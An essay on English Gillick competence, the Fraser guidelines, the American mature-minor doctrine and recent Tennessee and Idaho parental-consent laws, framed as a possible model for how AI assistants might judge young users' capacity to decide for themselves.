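# Gillick competence and the mature-minor doctrine as models for how AI assistants defer to young users

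## What did the Gillick case decide?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT usually can't be sure who is typing. When a user who may be a minor (under 18 in England and most American states) asks for help with a decision of their own, the assistant can either act on that decision or protect the user from it by withholding an answer, redirecting the user or adding safeguards. Companies mostly base this choice on age. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* ranks safety above privacy and freedom for teenagers, and *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rolling out a separate version of ChatGPT to every under-18 it could detect.

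In English medical law, patients under 16 can consent to a particular treatment if they have sufficient understanding and intelligence to do so, which is known as Gillick competence. The rule sets no minimum age, so a doctor deciding whether a 14-year-old can agree to a course of tablets has to find out what that patient understands about that treatment. The rule comes from *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, and is named after Victoria Gillick, who lost the case. Some American states have a similar rule, the mature-minor doctrine. Testing what one person understands about one matter is the obvious alternative to an age rule. However, the 1985 decision was much more conditional than the popular label suggests.

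### Consent, capacity and parental responsibility

Outside emergencies, a doctor who examines or treats a patient without valid consent commits a trespass to the person, in plain terms an assault, even if the treatment helps the patient. Adults have the legal power to consent for themselves, and parents have the power to consent for a young child. This parental power is part of what English lawyers now call parental responsibility, the rights and duties by which parents decide for a child. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell points out that under the Children Act 1989 parents' powers come with duties, and the child's welfare is the paramount consideration in matters of upbringing.

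Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision. Under section 8 of the *Family Law Reform Act 1969*, a minor of 16 or 17 can consent to surgical, medical or dental treatment as effectively as an adult, and the doctor need not also ask a parent. This includes diagnosis and accompanying procedures such as anaesthetics. The Medical Defence Union, which advises doctors on legal matters, explains in *Gillick competence* that they can therefore presume capacity from 16.

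Parliament decided nothing about younger patients. Subsection (3) provides only that the section does not invalidate any consent that would have been valid without it. Mrs Gillick's lawyers argued that Parliament would not have needed to empower 16-year-olds if minors could already consent, so nobody under 16 could. Lord Fraser and Lord Scarman, who gave the two leading speeches in the House of Lords, thought subsection (3) ruled out that inference. Parliament had cleared up a doubt about older minors and left younger ones under the common law, the law that judges develop case by case. No court had yet settled exactly what their position under the common law was.

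### The guidance and the three courts

The dispute began in family planning clinics. A 1973 Act required the Secretary of State to arrange contraceptive advice and treatment through the National Health Service, and Parliament had set no minimum age for patients. In May 1974 the Department of Health and Social Security sent health authorities a memorandum with a section on young people, which Lord Justice Parker summarized in the Court of Appeal's *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1984). The department cited 1,490 births and 2,804 induced abortions among girls under 16, left the decision about contraception to the doctor, and passed on advice from the Medical Defence Union that staff should not contact a child's parents without the child's permission.

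The text caused public concern, and in December 1980 the department replaced it with a more cautious one. It said doctors should always try to persuade the child to involve a parent, and should start by assuming that it would be "most unusual" to advise on contraception without parental consent. But it also warned that if doctors abandoned confidentiality for under-16s, some would not seek advice at all, particularly those whose parents were unconcerned, entirely unresponsive or grossly disturbed. In such exceptional cases, the department left the decision to the doctor's clinical judgment.

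Victoria Gillick, a Roman Catholic, had four daughters under 16 and later had a fifth. In January 1981 she asked her local health authority to assure her in writing that no clinic would give any of them contraceptive or abortion treatment without her consent. The authority replied that the final decision must be one of clinical judgment. In March she wrote again, formally forbidding the treatment, and in August 1982 she sued both the authority and the department, mainly seeking a declaration that the guidance was unlawful. Nobody suggested that any of her daughters was likely to seek contraception without her knowledge, so the courts had no particular girl whose understanding they could examine.

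Mr Justice Woolf dismissed the action in 1983. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision on 20 December 1984 and held that a doctor could not give an under-16 contraceptive treatment without a parent's consent, except in an emergency or with a court's permission. The department appealed, and on 17 October 1985 the House of Lords restored the guidance by three votes to two. Lords Fraser, Scarman and Bridge formed the majority, and Lords Brandon and Templeman dissented. Across the three courts, five of the nine judges sided with Mrs Gillick.

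The issue before the Lords was narrower than the publicity suggested. To win, Mrs Gillick had to show that parents had an absolute veto, even in the "most unusual" cases. The department had only to show that a doctor could sometimes lawfully go ahead without the parents' consent.

### Lord Scarman's test

Lord Fraser and Lord Scarman both held that parental rights exist for the child's benefit, so that parents can carry out their duties. Scarman traced the idea to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, who derived a parent's power from the duties of maintenance, protection and education. If the right exists to protect the child, it should shrink as the child needs less protection. Both judges adopted Lord Denning's description of it as a "dwindling right" that begins as control and ends as little more than advice.

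Older cases had favoured parental authority. In 1883 English judges upheld a father's right to restrict his 17-year-old daughter's communication with her mother, though nobody had alleged anything against the mother's character. The Court of Appeal relied on that case in finding for Mrs Gillick, but Lord Fraser called it a historical curiosity.

Lord Scarman based his test on the parents' dwindling right. He held that their right to decide about medical treatment ends once the child has "a sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what the doctor is proposing. Whether a given child has reached that point is a question of fact. Until then the parents decide, except in exceptional situations such as an emergency, parental neglect, abandonment, or a parent nobody can find.

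The word "fully" makes Scarman's test demanding. He said that before a girl under 16 can consent to contraceptive treatment, she must understand more than the medical advice. She must also be mature enough to see what the decision involves for her. This includes moral and family questions, especially her relationship with her parents, the long-term emotional effects of pregnancy and of ending one, and the health risks of sex at her age, which contraception reduces but does not remove. The doctor has to be satisfied that she can appraise all of this. A girl who could explain accurately how the pill works, when to take it and what side effects to expect would have shown only a small part of the understanding he required. In *Axon* (2006), a High Court case in which another mother challenged later guidance, Mr Justice Silber called the requirement a "high threshold" when he applied it to abortion,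 and expected many young girls to fall short of it.

The test applies to each decision separately, so the same 14-year-old may have capacity to consent to one treatment but not another. It covers only consent, and later judges were much less willing to let competent minors refuse treatment. In *Re S* (2025), the Court of Appeal confined the legal force of *Gillick* to medical treatment.

### Lord Fraser's five conditions

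Lord Fraser agreed that a minor under 16 could have the capacity to consent. He thought it verged on the absurd to say that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set, when someone of that age can make some contracts, sue, and give evidence on oath. He also found nothing in the statutes that separated contraception from other treatment on this point.

For contraception, though, he wanted more than capacity before a doctor acted without the parents. He set out five conditions, which doctors now call the Fraser guidelines. The doctor must be satisfied of every one:

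1. The girl, although under 16, will understand the doctor's advice.
2. The doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents that she is seeking contraceptive advice, or to let the doctor tell them.
3. She is very likely to start having sex, or to carry on, whether or not she gets contraception.
4. Without the advice or treatment, her physical health, her mental health or both will probably suffer.
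5. Her best interests require the doctor to give the advice, the treatment or both without parental consent.

Only the condition about understanding overlaps with Scarman's test, and Fraser's version is less demanding because the girl has only to understand the advice. The other conditions concern her circumstances. The doctor must have tried and failed to involve her parents, and must then predict both her behaviour and the effect on her health. Fraser had in mind cases like that of a 15-year-old in local authority care, pregnant for the second time, for whom a judge had ordered a contraceptive device in 1981 because the authority could not monitor what she did. The last condition concerns the girl's best interests, the standard by which a court or professional decides what is best for a particular person. The doctor judges whether this condition is met, and may decide that it is not even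 if the girl is entirely clear about what she wants.

Scarman's test and Fraser's conditions can therefore lead to different results for the same patient. Suppose a 15-year-old understands everything on Scarman's list, but her doctor believes she would take advice to wait. Under Scarman's test, she has capacity and her parents' right to decide has ended. Under Fraser's conditions, the doctor should not prescribe contraception without involving her parents, because she is not very likely to have sex regardless. Scarman was asking who holds the right to decide, while Fraser was asking the somewhat different question of when a doctor is justified in leaving the parents out, which he thought depended on the welfare of the particular child.

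In practice the two speeches are closer than this suggests. Scarman expressly agreed with Fraser and also left the doctor some discretion. If the girl will not involve her parents, he said, the doctor should not prescribe unless her circumstances justify going ahead without them. Lord Bridge agreed with both speeches and gave no further guidance, so the majority never explained how they fit together. Twenty years later, in the High Court, Mr Justice Silber offered a way to combine them. He kept all five conditions, adapted them to cover sexually transmitted infections and abortion, and added Scarman's fuller idea of understanding to the condition about advice, so the young person must now understand every aspect of the advice, including the possible adverse consequences.

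On Silber's reading, a young patient who wants contraception without her parents' knowledge must understand the treatment, and a doctor must judge that it would serve her interests. Women's Legal Landmarks, a project on women's legal history, credits the case with ensuring that girls under 16 could lawfully make autonomous medical decisions. That fairly reflects Scarman's statement of principle, but it leaves out four of the five conditions a doctor had to establish before prescribing the pill confidentially.

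### The argument over certainty

Lord Justice Parker had argued well for an age rule in the Court of Appeal. He reasoned that either parents control a child up to a fixed age, or someone must determine, for every question that arises before majority, whether this child understands the matter well enough to decide it responsibly. He found the second possibility "singularly unattractive and impracticable", particularly in medicine. Chief Justice Cockburn had taken a similar view in 1860, when he rejected the idea that a girl's "intellectual precocity" could lower the age at which she might choose to leave her father, which he took to be 16. Cockburn thought precocity made matters worse, because a clever girl whom nobody controlled might do herself irreparable harm.

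In the House of Lords, Lord Fraser replied that, in ordinary experience, sensible parents relax their control gradually, depending on the child's understanding, rather than keeping complete control until a particular birthday and then ending it overnight. He thought it would be unrealistic for a court to ignore this.

Lord Scarman granted that certainty is always an advantage in law and sometimes a necessity. But he thought regulating growing up by age would be artificial, because it would impose "fixed limits where nature knows only a continuous process". He recognised that the law already set some age limits. Blackstone wrote that a boy could swear allegiance at 12, marry or choose a guardian at 14, and act as an executor at 18, all before majority at 21. Scarman read these as points where lawmakers had needed certainty for a particular purpose and had left the underlying principle intact.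 He thought Parliament should set any further age limit after considering everything relevant, which a court cannot do because it hears only the evidence that the parties bring.

This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks that a birthday tracks maturity. It is a weaker answer to Parker's complaint about practicability, because a gradual process is harder to judge than a date of birth, and someone has to judge it in each consultation without a court's help. Scarman accepted this uncertainty. He said it was "the price" of keeping the law in line with experience, since many girls can make sensible decisions about many things before 16.

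Scarman was willing to leave this discretion to doctors because they belong to a highly trained profession that Parliament regulates and that enforces a strict ethical code. A doctor who abused the power to prescribe for under-16s would face severe professional penalties. Fraser's conditions did not allow doctors to disregard parents whenever it suited them, and he too expected the profession to discipline any who did. Scarman even suggested that professional standards might protect parents and children better than a legal dividing line, because any general line is sure to cause injustice or injury to health in some cases.

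He cited no figures on how often doctors misjudge a young patient's understanding or how often they face discipline for it. His confidence may well have been justified in 1985, but it was confidence in particular institutions, which matters for any proposal to have an AI assistant apply a similar test.

### The dissents

Lord Brandon thought everyone had skipped the first question a court should ask, which was whether anybody may lawfully provide contraception to a girl under 16. Only then should it ask whether her parents must consent. Parliament had made it a crime in 1885 for a man to have sex with a girl under 16. The girl committed no offence, because the law was meant to protect her from herself. He reasoned that the criminal law and the fear of pregnancy both deterred such couples, and that contraception largely removes the fear of pregnancy, so supplying it encourages what Parliament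 had forbidden.

Brandon had two replies to the objection that some girls will have sex anyway. First, a girl who asks for contraception shows that she is worried about pregnancy, so the fear of it still deters her to some extent. Second, if she can get contraception by threatening to have sex without it, the law is tolerating something close to blackmail. He thought the proper response was "Wait till you are 16," so a parent's agreement made no difference. This went well beyond what Mrs Gillick had asked for. He also doubted that the judge in the 1981 case had any power to order contraception for the girl in care.

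Lord Bridge acknowledged the logic of the argument that a doctor who prescribes contraception to a girl under 16 aids a crime, but he rejected its conclusion. He reasoned that Parliament had made sex with such girls a crime to protect them from its consequences, above all pregnancy. Where the threat of prosecution would not deter the sex, a doctor who prevented pregnancy was serving the same policy. Lord Scarman added that a doctor who prescribes in good faith for the patient's health lacks the guilty mind required for aiding a crime.

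Brandon dissented in *Gillick* because he thought the treatment unlawful whoever agreed to it, so he did not rule on the individual test of a child's ability to consent. In a kidnapping case the year before, he had written that an older child's ability to consent to being taken away depends on the child's understanding and intelligence. He treated this as a question of fact for the jury, though he would not expect juries to find that ability often in a child under 14. Fraser and Scarman both relied on that passage.

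Lord Templeman dissented on contraception, but he accepted that an intelligent 15-year-old could consent to the removal of tonsils or a troublesome appendix. He also accepted that a doctor could sometimes rely on a minor's consent even if a parent objected, depending on the treatment and on the minor's age and understanding. Four of the five Lords therefore endorsed some form of individual test for medical treatment. Templeman treated contraception differently because he thought that deciding to have sex requires understanding its emotional consequences for the girl, her partner and her family, and he doubted that a girl under 16 could form a balanced judgment about it. He took the criminal statute as a sign that Parliament shared this doubt.

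Templeman's best objection is that a doctor at a clinic knows only what the girl chooses to say. She can plausibly describe her parents as "entirely unresponsive" when they merely disagree with her, and a doctor who has agreed not to tell them cannot hear their side. The parents lose the chance to help her and will probably find out eventually, with some harm to the family. Templeman made exceptions for emergencies and for parents who had abandoned or abused their role, but in most of these cases he wanted the doctor to inform the parents afterwards. The majority's reliance on professional discipline does not fully answer this objection, because discipline deters bad faith and carelessness but does little to help a conscientious doctor who has heard only one side.

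Templeman also complained that neither side had evidence for its predictions. Supporters of confidential treatment predicted fewer pregnancies, and supporters of parental control predicted less under-age sex. The litigation itself produced some evidence. For the ten months between the Court of Appeal's ruling and its reversal, the department told doctors not to prescribe contraceptives to under-16s without parental consent or a court order, except in emergencies. According to the figures before Mr Justice Silber in the High Court, the number of young women under 16 seeking contraceptive advice fell by just under a third in that period, from 1.7 to 1.2 per thousand residents, and did not recover until 1988–89 at the earliest.

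Silber considered this clear and powerful evidence that young people stay away when they cannot count on confidentiality. It is a before-and-after comparison from a single episode, but the drop is large and came when one would expect it. It does not settle Templeman's point about pregnancies, because a fall in consultations does not show what happened to the girls who stayed away. Silber also accepted that no statistics showed unequivocally that ending confidentiality would lead to more sexually transmitted illness.

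## How do American courts decide whether a minor is mature enough?

The United States has no national counterpart to *Gillick*. Each state makes its own law on medical consent, and a doctor typically needs a parent's agreement before treating anyone under 18. Every state also makes exceptions, according to *Minor Consent and Confidentiality* (English and Gudeman, 2024), a guide to these laws. Some exceptions depend on the minor's status, such as whether she is married or emancipated, meaning that a court has declared her legally independent of her parents. Others depend on the type of care. Tennessee lets doctors treat minors for sexually transmitted infections and drug abuse without asking a parent, and lets a 16-year-old with a mental illness agree to outpatient treatment.

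These exceptions don't require anyone to assess what the patient understands. In Illinois in 1987, for example, a married 17-year-old could consent to an operation, but an unmarried classmate who understood it just as well could not. The mature-minor doctrine instead lets minors consent to treatment if they are mature enough. State supreme courts in Tennessee, Illinois and West Virginia adopted it between 1987 and 1992, but they disagreed about who should judge maturity and how much proof to require.

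### *Cardwell v. Bechtol* and the rule of sevens

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987). Sandra Cardwell was 17 years and seven months old and had back pain. Two specialists had diagnosed a herniated disc, but she and her parents hoped to avoid surgery. In April 1982 she left school early to see the family doctor about a sore throat, then decided on impulse to visit Dr E. L. Bechtol, an osteopath who had treated her father. Bechtol examined her briefly, concluded that the disc was not the problem, and manipulated her neck, spine and legs for about 15 minutes. She paid him with one of the blank cheques her father had signed for her to use. By that evening she could not walk unaided. She had surgery on the disc three days later, and at the time of the trial she still lacked normal bowel control and full feeling in one leg.

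She and her parents sued, but their malpractice claim failed because they had no expert who knew the professional standards for osteopaths. Their remaining claim was battery, which means touching someone without valid consent, so the case depended on whether a 17-year-old could consent. The jury found for Bechtol. An appeal court reversed the verdict because Tennessee had never recognised a mature-minor rule, but the state's Supreme Court adopted the rule and restored the verdict.

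The Cardwells argued that the legislature, by letting doctors treat minors without parental consent in a few listed situations, had ruled out any others. Mrs Gillick's lawyers had made a similar argument from the 1969 Act, and it failed in Tennessee too. The court held that piecemeal statutes do not stop judges from developing the common law. It also quoted an Ohio judge who wrote in 1956 that the parental-consent rule existed to protect parents, who might have to pay for a child's support after an operation went badly, and did not rest on any incapacity of minors. Another judge in that case asked whether every high school football player risked being sued for assault by his opponents.

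To decide who is mature, the court started from an old common-law scheme called the rule of sevens, which courts had used for crimes, negligence and the competence of witnesses. It sets out three age bands:

- Under 7, a child has no capacity.
- From 7 to 14, the law presumes that the child lacks capacity, but evidence can rebut the presumption.
- From 14 to the age of majority, the law presumes that the minor has capacity, and again evidence can rebut this.

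Within these bands, capacity depends on the minor's age, ability, experience, education, training, maturity or judgment, and her conduct and demeanour at the time. The court also listed the nature of the treatment, its risks and probable consequences, and the minor's ability to appreciate them. A jury decides all of this as a question of fact. A doctor who treats a 15-year-old on her own consent benefits from the presumption that she has capacity, but he can still lose a battery suit if a jury hears convincing evidence that she was immature.

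Bechtol never assessed Cardwell's maturity. He thought from her manner that she was an adult, and he did not ask about her parents. The evidence of her maturity came out only at trial, and none of it concerned spinal manipulation. She had good grades, planned to go to college, had driven since she was 16, and had used her father's cheques responsibly since she was 14. She testified that she did not know exactly what the treatment involved and that Bechtol had not explained it or mentioned any risks. The court still thought the jury could find her consent informed, because the osteopaths who gave evidence described manipulation as a minor treatment with few risks. The court therefore accepted much less than the full understanding that Lord Scarman required.

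The presumption matters most when there is little evidence about the minor's maturity. English and Gudeman describe a later Tennessee case, *Roddy v. Volunteer Medical Clinic* (1996), in which a 15-year-old had consented to an abortion. The malpractice suit failed partly because the plaintiffs offered no evidence to rebut the presumption that she was mature.

### *In re E.G.* and the proof a court demands

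Cardwell was asking for treatment, but in *In re E.G.* (1989) the Illinois Supreme Court had to decide whether a mature minor could also refuse it. E.G. was 17 when doctors diagnosed her with leukaemia in February 1987. She and her mother, Rosie Denton, were Jehovah's Witnesses and refused blood transfusions, though Denton agreed to any other treatment. E.G.'s doctor testified that without transfusions she would probably die within a month. Transfusions with chemotherapy bring remission in about 80% of such patients, but only 20 to 25% survive long term.

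The state asked a juvenile court to declare E.G. neglected, and the judge appointed a hospital lawyer as temporary guardian to consent for her. After several transfusions, she was strong enough to testify. She told the judge that she did not want to die, that the decision was her own, and that she understood its consequences. A psychiatrist who specialised in assessing minors' competence said she was as mature as someone aged 18 to 21. The judge called her mature and fully aware that she would die without treatment, but ruled that the state's interest outweighed her wishes.

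The Illinois Supreme Court held that a mature minor has a common-law right to consent to treatment or refuse it, but a trial judge must decide whether the minor is mature unless a statute provides otherwise. There must be clear and convincing evidence that she can appreciate the consequences of her actions and exercise the judgment of an adult. This standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but looser than the criminal standard. The court required a judge's involvement because Illinois values the sanctity of life and because the state has a duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves. That duty weakens as a minor grows older, but it is stronger when the treatment could save her life.

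The judge must still weigh a mature minor's right against four state interests: preserving life, protecting third parties, preventing suicide and maintaining the ethical integrity of the medical profession. The court considered the protection of third parties, mainly the family, the most important of these. If Denton had wanted her daughter to accept blood, her opposition would have weighed heavily against the refusal. Two patients with the same understanding could therefore get different rulings if only one had her mother's support. In this respect the decision resembles Lord Fraser's conditions more than Scarman's test, since the result depends partly on circumstances other than the patient's understanding.

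A dissent in the Illinois Supreme Court case, also reported as *People v. E.G.*, objected that the precedents for the majority's rule concerned minors who consented to treatment. The dissent argued that letting minors refuse necessary treatment, which can amount to letting them take their own lives, contradicts the state's ancient duty to protect them. English and Canadian courts have faced the same objection. The majority did not have to apply its rule to E.G., because she had turned 18 in November 1987. It sent the case back only so that the trial court could erase the neglect finding against her mother.

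### *Belcher* and the doctor's risk

Illinois relied on a judge and Tennessee on a jury after the event, but in most consultations the doctor has to decide first. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia addressed that problem in *Belcher v. Charleston Area Medical Center* (1992). Larry Belcher Jr., who had muscular dystrophy, was 17 years and eight months old when he stopped breathing in December 1986 and doctors put him on a respirator. They took him off it four days later. His doctor, M. B. Ayoubi, told him that the tube could be reinserted if necessary, and Larry shook his head. Later that day his parents signed a note telling staff not to resuscitate him or reinsert the tube. According to Ayoubi, they had decided against both measures unless Larry asked for them. Nobody consulted Larry about the order, and he died early the next morning.

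Larry's parents then sued, arguing partly that Ayoubi should have asked him. Ayoubi replied that the disease had left Larry emotionally immature, that medication had reduced his capacity, that discussing the decision with him would have made him anxious and less likely to survive, and that his parents had wanted him left out. The trial judge had told the jury that anyone under 18 is a child and that parents ordinarily consent for their children. The higher court adopted the mature-minor doctrine and ordered a new trial on Ayoubi's liability so that a jury could consider how mature Larry had been.

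The court used nearly the same factors as Tennessee, but it treated the rule of sevens only as a possible starting point and refused to set a specific age. It thought experience of illness could matter a good deal, because a young person treated for years for the same condition may well be able to take part in decisions about it. It also admitted putting doctors in a difficult position and said that others would often second-guess them. Doctors must use their best medical judgment and should record the finding of maturity in the patient's records.

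Under *Belcher*, if a parent and a minor disagree, a doctor who assesses the minor's maturity in good faith is immune from liability for failing to get the parent's consent. This protects a doctor who mistakes an immature patient for a competent one, but it does not clearly protect a doctor who makes the opposite mistake. *Belcher* also requires a mature minor's own consent, so a doctor who relies on the parents alone may have treated the patient without valid consent, which was the claim against Ayoubi. The court did not explain why good faith should excuse only one of the two mistakes.

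### Presumptions compared with an open question

In England, a minor under 16 may or may not have capacity, so a doctor who knows little about a 15-year-old cannot rely on her consent. Tennessee presumes that she has capacity because she is over 14, so the lack of evidence counts in her favour. England applies the same test to a 13-year-old, but Tennessee presumes that she lacks capacity. Illinois requires the minor's side to prove maturity even at 17, at least when her life is at stake.

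A presumption partly answers Lord Justice Parker's complaint about practicability, because it gives doctors and juries a starting point, and they need strong evidence only to depart from it. Its weakness is the choice of ages. The Tennessee court took 7 and 14 from the law of crimes and accidents, and pointed to driving licences and the fall in the age of majority from 21 to 18 as signs that they still made sense. It cited no research on what 14-year-olds understand about medical treatment. All three leading cases also concerned 17-year-olds, so they offer much more guidance on patients close to adulthood than on the younger teenagers for whom the presumption makes the most difference.

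### How legislatures have cut the doctrine back

All three courts based the doctrine on common law, which a legislature can override, and the West Virginia court said so expressly. In Tennessee, the conflict arose over vaccines in 2021, when the state's vaccine chief, Dr Michelle Fiscus, sent health care providers a memo on vaccinating teenagers without parental consent. The memo gave guidance based on the rule of sevens. According to Cityview's *Parental Consent*, a doctor could treat a patient of 14 or over without a parent's consent unless the doctor believed the patient was not mature enough. The memo angered Republican leaders, and the health department fired Fiscus, according to WKMS (2023), a public radio station.

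The legislature responded with the Mature Minor Doctrine Clarification Act, which became law in May 2023. LegiScan's *TN HB1380* (2023) lists 14 sponsors, all Republicans. The act forbids health care providers to vaccinate a minor without a parent's or guardian's informed consent, and a provider who does so can lose their licence. It makes exceptions for emergencies and for some minors, such as those emancipated by a court. John Ragan, the House sponsor, told the radio station Mix 104.1 that parents are responsible for their children's well-being and should have the final say in all their health care decisions.

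In its findings, the Tennessee General Assembly described *Cardwell* as a decision about tort law and juries that left the general rule of parental consent in place. That description is accurate but incomplete, since the court had warned that it was not giving doctors a general licence to treat minors, but doctors worry about tort liability when deciding whether to treat, so a rule that removes it also affects medical practice. The Assembly also quoted the United States Supreme Court's 1979 view that most children cannot make sound judgments about many decisions, including their need for medical care. That claim is about children in general, whereas *Cardwell* allowed for exceptions.

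Tennessee's *Families' Rights and Responsibilities Act*, in force since July 2024, goes further by requiring a parent's consent for almost all medical treatment, medication and counselling. It also lets parents sue providers who knowingly ignore the rule. However, the Act applies "except as otherwise provided by statutory law, case law, or court order". According to a commentary from Best Lawyers, this preserves existing exceptions. *Cardwell* is case law, so the mature-minor doctrine probably still applies in Tennessee to everything except vaccination, though few doctors may want to rely on it when they could lose their licence for a mistake.

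In May 2026 Tennessee also gave parents access to all of a child's medical records, as far as federal law allows. According to BillTrack50's *TN SB0259* (2026), this includes records of treatment that minors can get without parental consent. A 15-year-old can still consent to treatment for an infection, but her parents may now be able to read about it. The fall in clinic visits in England in 1985 suggests that some young people will avoid clinics because their parents might find out.

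Idaho made the broadest change. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 1329, gives parents a fundamental right to make health care decisions for children under 18 and, with few exceptions, forbids anyone to provide health care to a minor without a parent's consent. In support of the law, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Idaho governor signs bill safeguarding parental rights, medical decision making* (2024) argued that parents love and know their child best, and that officials across the country were trying to replace them. The ACLU of Idaho's *Parental Involvement Law Affecting Young People’s Access to Medical Care* warned that the law would endanger young people's health and autonomy by taking away confidential care. In the Idaho Democratic Party's *New Idaho Law Protects Predators Over Minors*, a legislator who had opposed the bill described suicidal teenagers whose parents reject mental health services,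 and older teenagers in religious communities that withhold all medical care.

Better evidence about maturity would not resolve this disagreement. In Scarman's view, a child's understanding could end the parents' right to decide. But if that right is fundamental and lasts until 18, as in Idaho, even a 17-year-old's perfect understanding does not end it. Most of the opponents' examples support access to particular kinds of care, which a legislature can grant without assessing anyone's maturity.

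Idaho has since done so for some kinds of care. Brown (2025) reported that Kelly Anthon, the state senator who wrote the 2024 law, told colleagues the next year about a minor with a broken femur who did not get immediate treatment at a hospital because nobody could find the parents. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 860* (2026), in force since 31 March 2026, widens the emergency exception and adds exceptions for first aid, pregnancy care, treatment after a violent crime and calls to the state's suicide hotline. The House passed it unanimously, according to KIVI-TV's *Idaho House passes bill updating parental consent rules for minors’ medical care*. The bill also repealed the law that let minors consent to treatment for sexually transmitted and other communicable diseases, and ended the right of patients aged 14 to 17 to apply for their own admission to psychiatric care.

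Idaho still has one statute that tests the individual minor's maturity, and it covers contraception, the treatment at issue in *Gillick*. McCue's *2026 Idaho Legislative Updates* (2026) notes that this older statute allows examinations, prescriptions and devices for patients who are "sufficiently intelligent and mature". Holland & Hart's *Changes to Idaho's Minor Consent Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says it can be argued that the legislature meant to keep such statutes, because it amended other consent laws and left these alone. But the sponsors of the 2024 law stated that it would supersede any conflicting provision, and the firm warns that providers who rely on the older statutes do so at their own risk.

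## Can a competent minor be overruled?

In England, a competent minor can consent to treatment on her own, but her refusal can be overruled. If a 15-year-old who passes the *Gillick* test agrees to an operation, her parents cannot veto it. If she refuses it, a court can still authorise it, and one influential judge thought her parents could too. The House of Lords did not settle this in *Gillick*, which concerned girls who wanted treatment. The Court of Appeal considered refusal a few years later, in two cases about psychiatric patients.

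### Lord Donaldson and the sources of consent

*Re R* (1991) concerned a girl of 15 years and 10 months in an adolescent psychiatric unit, who was psychotic at some times and lucid at others. The local authority responsible for her agreed that the unit could give her antipsychotic drugs, but changed its mind after she telephoned a social worker, sounding rational, and objected to them. The unit would not keep her unless it could medicate her, so the authority asked the High Court to decide. The Court of Appeal held that she was not competent, because her understanding came and went with her illness, and it allowed the unit to medicate her without her consent.

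That finding was enough to decide the case, but the judges added that a court could override even a competent minor. Lord Donaldson, who presided, said that parents could do so too. Lord Scarman had said in *Gillick* that the parents' right to "determine" treatment ends when the child has enough understanding. Donaldson read "determine" as covering both a power to consent and a power to veto. On his reading, the parents of a competent child lose their veto but can still consent if she refuses. He compared consent to a key, with the child and her parents each holding one and the doctor needing only one to unlock the door. Neither of the other judges adopted this reading, and it is hard to reconcile with Scarman's "dwindling right".

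*Re W* (1992) tested the same reasoning on an older patient, W, a 16-year-old orphan in local authority care who had anorexia nervosa. The authority wanted to move her to a specialist unit, and she refused. The trial judge found her competent but authorised the move. By the time of the appeal, her weight had fallen to about 35 kilograms, and the Court of Appeal ordered the transfer.

In *Re W*, the girl's lawyers argued that if section 8 of the 1969 Act made her consent as effective as an adult's, it must also have given her an adult's power to refuse. The court replied that the section mentions only consent. It makes a parent's agreement unnecessary but not ineffective. Donaldson also relied on subsection (3), which had helped younger minors in *Gillick*, to preserve the parents' power to consent against an older minor's wishes.

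Donaldson explained that consent has two purposes. Clinically, it secures the patient's cooperation, which makes treatment easier and more likely to work. Legally, it protects the doctor from a claim or a criminal charge for touching the patient. He now regretted comparing consent to a key, because keys can lock doors as well as open them, and preferred to call it a legal "flak jacket". A competent minor, someone with parental responsibility or the court can give consent. Any of them can withdraw it, but the doctor may still treat the patient, though he is never obliged to, as long as he has consent from one of the others.

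This explains the asymmetry well if consent is mainly a defence for doctors, because a doctor whose patient refuses can look for another defence. It is less convincing if consent is meant to let patients control what happens to their bodies, since protecting a doctor from a lawsuit does nothing for a patient who says no. Donaldson acknowledged the alarming consequence that a doctor could legally perform an abortion on an unwilling 16-year-old with her parents' consent. He trusted medical ethics to prevent this unless the abortion was in her best interests. Scarman had placed similar trust in the profession, but in cases where the patient wanted the treatment.

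Lord Donaldson's view about parents was not needed for either decision, because a court authorised the treatment in both cases. The court's own power to overrule a minor is much better established, but neither patient was a clear example of a competent minor. R was not competent, and Donaldson doubted the finding that W was, since anorexia can itself produce a wish to refuse treatment. Lord Justice Balcombe thought a court using this power should start with a strong inclination to follow the minor's wishes, while Lord Justice Nolan put more weight on the court's duty to see that children, as far as possible, survive to 18.

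### Competent refusals of blood

The later English cases mostly concern Jehovah's Witnesses who, like E.G. in Illinois, refused blood transfusions. These patients are often articulate and tend to understand the medicine well, so their refusals are harder to dismiss as confusion or illness.

In *Re X (No 2)* (2021), a 15-year-old had sickle cell syndrome, an inherited blood disease that causes repeated crises, and her doctors expected to need blood products to treat them. Sir James Munby, a retired head of the family courts sitting as a High Court judge, accepted that she was Gillick competent. He rejected her lawyers' arguments that her decision should therefore be final and that *Re R* and *Re W* no longer represented the law. According to Cave and Cave (2023) in *Skeleton Keys to Hospital Doors*, the judge held that her views were relevant but not decisive, so the court could authorise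 transfusion against her wishes. They add that he suggested even a minor with capacity has a form of autonomy inferior to an adult's.

The Court of Appeal confirmed this approach in December 2021, when it heard the cases of two older teenagers, both Jehovah's Witnesses, together. E was 16 years and 8 months old, F was 17 years and 5 months, and both were competent (Granet, 2021, *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*). E had acute appendicitis and agreed in writing to surgery, but not to a blood transfusion. She came to the hearing with her father and without a lawyer. Cafcass, the body that represents children's interests in the English family courts, supported giving her blood if she bled severely. F had crashed his motorbike and torn his spleen, which could start bleeding again without warning.

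Both High Court judges allowed doctors to transfuse if necessary. E's order applied only if she lost a significant amount of blood, and F's lasted 21 days, although his hospital had first asked for 100. Neither patient needed a transfusion. *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021), a summary by the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, reports that, on the evidence, E's chance of bleeding to death was no more than a "very theoretical possibility". On appeal, E and F argued that a court should strongly presume in favour of a competent young person's decision and override it only if it would probably cause death or serious harm. They would have won on that test because their risks were remote.

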